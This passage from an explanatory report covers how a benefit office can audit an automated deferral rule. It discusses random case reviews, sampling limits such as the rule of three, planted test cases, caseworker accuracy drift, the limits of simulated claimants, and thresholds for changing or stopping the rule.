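The office could assume that refused claimants resemble approved ones with similar files. That assumption fails if caseworkers acted on something not in the file, such as a remark made by phone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results for that situation. It gets a single estimate by assuming, among other things, that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are visible.

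A benefit office has one advantage over a lender, because it can still find out what income a refused claimant had last month, while a refused loan never produces a repayment record.

### Reviewing a random sample

American unemployment agencies already do this. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes how each state draws random samples of payments and denials every week. Investigators rework each case and record the cause of any error, who was responsible, and where in the process it was found. Each year, most states sample at least 480 payments, the smallest states sample at least 360, and every state samples 150 of each of three kinds of denial. The programme has data on payments from 1988 but began investigating denials only in 2001, so for 13 years it had no comparable measure of wrong denials. It was still running in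 December 2025, when the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gave states the dates for completing that year's samples.

Investigators finish about 98% of cases, but often without interviewing the claimant. In the 2024 figures, they had no claimant interview in 19% of payment cases and in 41% to 56% of denials, depending on the type of denial. They can use employers and other sources instead, but a wrong denial is presumably harder to detect without the claimant's account.

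In the UK, a fraud model scores requests for advances, which people can get before their first Universal Credit payment, and sends the riskiest requests to staff. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff also receive a random control group of requests. They don't see a risk score or know that a model made the referral, so they can't react to the model's involvement as Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians seem to have reacted to a deferral message. In 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at finding fraud as random selection.

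The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) compares how often the model refers people in each group with how often staff then refuse the payment. It calls a difference "notable" if one group's rate is less than 0.8 or more than 1.25 times that of the largest group. For some age groups, the model referred more people but staff refused a smaller share of them, which suggests the model was picking out the wrong requests. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, though staff refused payments to the two groups at equivalent rates. The department said it would retrain the model. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined concerns about nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

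In this check, the department could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the department's equality questions. The check also counts a referral as correct whenever staff refuse the payment, so a caseworker's mistaken refusal counts in the model's favour. The hardship office should therefore establish the true income for at least some of the cases in its sample.

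### What a clean sample leaves open

Each week the office's system treats 880 claims as complete. Reviewers check 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no missed gap. If a share *p* of all such claims hid a gap, the chance of finding none would be:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the true rate could still be about 1%, or roughly nine claims a week. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut to surgeons, known as the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is 3 ÷ *n*, provided that *n* is more than 30. The limits rise if the reviewers find something:

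| Missed gaps in 300 claims | Best estimate per week | Upper limit on the rate | Upper limit per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.6% | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.1% | 18 |

These limits hold only if reviewers catch every gap. If they catch only 80%, a clean sample is compatible with up to about 11 missed gaps a week. The limits are also of little use for small groups. A random sample of 300 would include only about 14 self-employed claimants, and finding no gaps among 14 people is compatible with a rate as high as 19%. The office should therefore review all 40 self-employed claims.

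Many audits use far smaller samples. HUD OIG (2024), the inspector general of the US housing department, gives a minimum sample of 65 for an important check if auditors will tolerate a 5% error rate and find no errors. In the hardship office, a 5% error rate would mean 44 missed gaps a week.

The upper limit is a poor figure for a budget. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that deliberately cautious estimates can cause problems in later calculations. If each missed gap costs £90, the upper limit of nine a week would cost about £800. But an analyst who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would expect a rate of 1 in 302 after 300 clean reviews, which is about three gaps a week, costing £260. Another common starting assumption gives half as much. The paper advises starting from what is already known, which for the office would include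 earlier audits.

### Planted cases and random changes to the rule

To plant a case, an auditor copies an old claim with a known income, deletes the income, and sends the copy through the live process. The auditor can then check whether the system detects the gap, what it hands to staff, and whether staff decide correctly. The copy needs a hidden marker so that it doesn't trigger a real payment or letter. Auditors can also use planted cases to measure how many gaps the reviewers catch, but these cases cover only the kinds of gap the auditors thought of.

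Easy test cases planted in the workload can fail to reveal a decline in staff accuracy. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined records of 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 small pictures, with ten attention checks mixed in. Only 18 people became less accurate by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the task, but nine of them passed the attention checks.

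The office can also vary its deferral rule at random. It normally pays employees by default, which covers about six claims a week. It could instead send one in ten of these to a caseworker, at an average loss of £43 each, or about £26 a week. To protect the claimant, it could pay her anyway and have the caseworker decide the claim without knowing about the payment. Comparing the caseworkers' decisions with the default would show whether staff still do worse on these claims.

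D'Amour explains that an auditor can run a program on past cases but can't use them to find out how a loan officer who had an AI's advice would have decided without it. Randomly assigning applicants to a stricter or a looser policy gives two groups that are alike on average, and the looser policy shows what happens to some people the stricter one would refuse. Using the results of both policies gives a narrower range for a new system's performance than using either alone.

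### When staff and caseloads change

A deferral rule fitted to last year's staff can become unreliable as experienced caseworkers leave or the mix of claims changes. The hardship office's rule can still be worth using after a bad year, because the break-even error rate for self-employed claims is 31%. An increase in errors that stayed below that rate would take time to detect. If the error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, staff who review six claims a week would make about five mistakes a month instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. The change would be much clearer over 13 weeks, when they would make about 16 mistakes instead of eight.

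Mou and colleagues designed a deferral rule that follows such changes. It sends a case to a person when:

*P*ₜ(person is right | *x*) ≥ max *P*(*y* | *x*)

The right-hand side is the system's chance of being right about case *x*. The left-hand side is the person's chance, and the *t* means that this chance can change from one case to the next. The researchers' main version estimates the person's chance with a neural network that keeps a memory of earlier cases and takes as input whether the person was right on the last case they handled. They compared this version with an ordinary rule that ignores time.

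| Test | Rule that ignores time | Rule that tracks the person |
|---|---|---|
| Small pictures, with the accuracy patterns of three real people | 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% correct | 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% correct |
| Hate speech, with a person whose accuracy falls steadily | 90.7% correct | 92.1% correct |
| Chest X-rays over a working week (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The people in these tests were simulated, and their accuracy changed within a session or a week, not over months. For the X-rays, the researchers took the pattern of changes from a study of tired radiologists, then amplified it because changes of a realistic size didn't alter any deferral decision. The picture results are stronger evidence, because the gains held for two of the three people when the researchers replayed those people's real answers. The third person's gain was too small to confirm.

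Most of the improvement came from learning a timetable of changes in a person's accuracy. For the person whose accuracy changed most, the tracking rule gained 3.3 points with feedback on recent answers and 3.0 without it. Staff turnover doesn't follow a timetable, so an office would depend more on the feedback. When the researchers extended one test beyond the training period and lowered the person's accuracy by 10 points, the tracking rule did 1.6 points worse than the rule that ignored time.

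A system that stops sending cases to a struggling caseworker gets no evidence of whether she has improved. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her a case occasionally to check, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), which tests a rule while experts' accuracy and availability both change. The office's lottery would serve the same purpose. Mou and colleagues also warn that managers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and would restrict the records to deferral decisions.

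### Tests on old files and simulated claimants

Running a new rule on last year's claims takes little effort and can expose software faults. But the files record only how claimants answered the old letter and how caseworkers handled the old queue. If the new rule sends staff mostly one kind of claim, their accuracy may change, as it did for people sorting galaxies in a study by Pesenti and colleagues.

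Simulated claimants can fill in the missing replies, but they tend to be too helpful, as Tang and colleagues found with their simulated operator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models with 451 people, all playing customers in the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start than the people did, objected less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably.

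*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that simulated the shopper changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so they could hide differences between groups that an audit should find. Because these errors vary, an office can't correct for them by subtracting a few points from every result. It therefore needs to test a new letter or deferral rule on a small random share of real claims before adopting it.

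### When to change or stop the rule

The public record of the UK's benefit-advance model, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, gives two reasons to retrain it: a significant fall in performance, or disparities between groups. It doesn't specify how large a fall is significant. An office that sets its limits before it sees the results will find it harder to explain away a bad one. The hardship office could derive most of its limits from its own costs:

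| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 77% of employees without an income figure prove eligible | Tighten: send their claims to staff |
| Caseworkers get more than 31% of self-employed claims wrong | Loosen: pay these claims by default while the cause is found |
| More than about 13.7 self-employed claims a week reach staff | Loosen: pay the excess by default |
| Two audits in a row find two or more missed gaps in 300 claims | Tighten: repair the list or the checks, and review more claims until the rate falls |
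| Wrong refusals in one group are over 1.25 times the rate in the largest group, by more than chance would explain | Stop refusing that group's claims without a second review |
| The system decides a planted claim on an invented £0 | Stop automatic decisions on any claim the fault could affect |

The fourth limit requires two audits because a single audit's result varies too much by chance. If the true rate were one gap in 300 claims, 26% of audits would find two or more gaps, but both audits would do so in only 7% of pairs. One planted claim is enough for the last limit because a program that invents an income once will probably do it again under the same conditions.

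The office also needs a fallback before it stops anything. Its caseworkers have time for only 15 reviews a week, so they can't handle 120 incomplete claims themselves. The office could return to the previous version of the software, or pay the affected claims provisionally and keep a list of them. With provisional payments, it would at first lose as much as it did from the fault, but it would know which claims to check.
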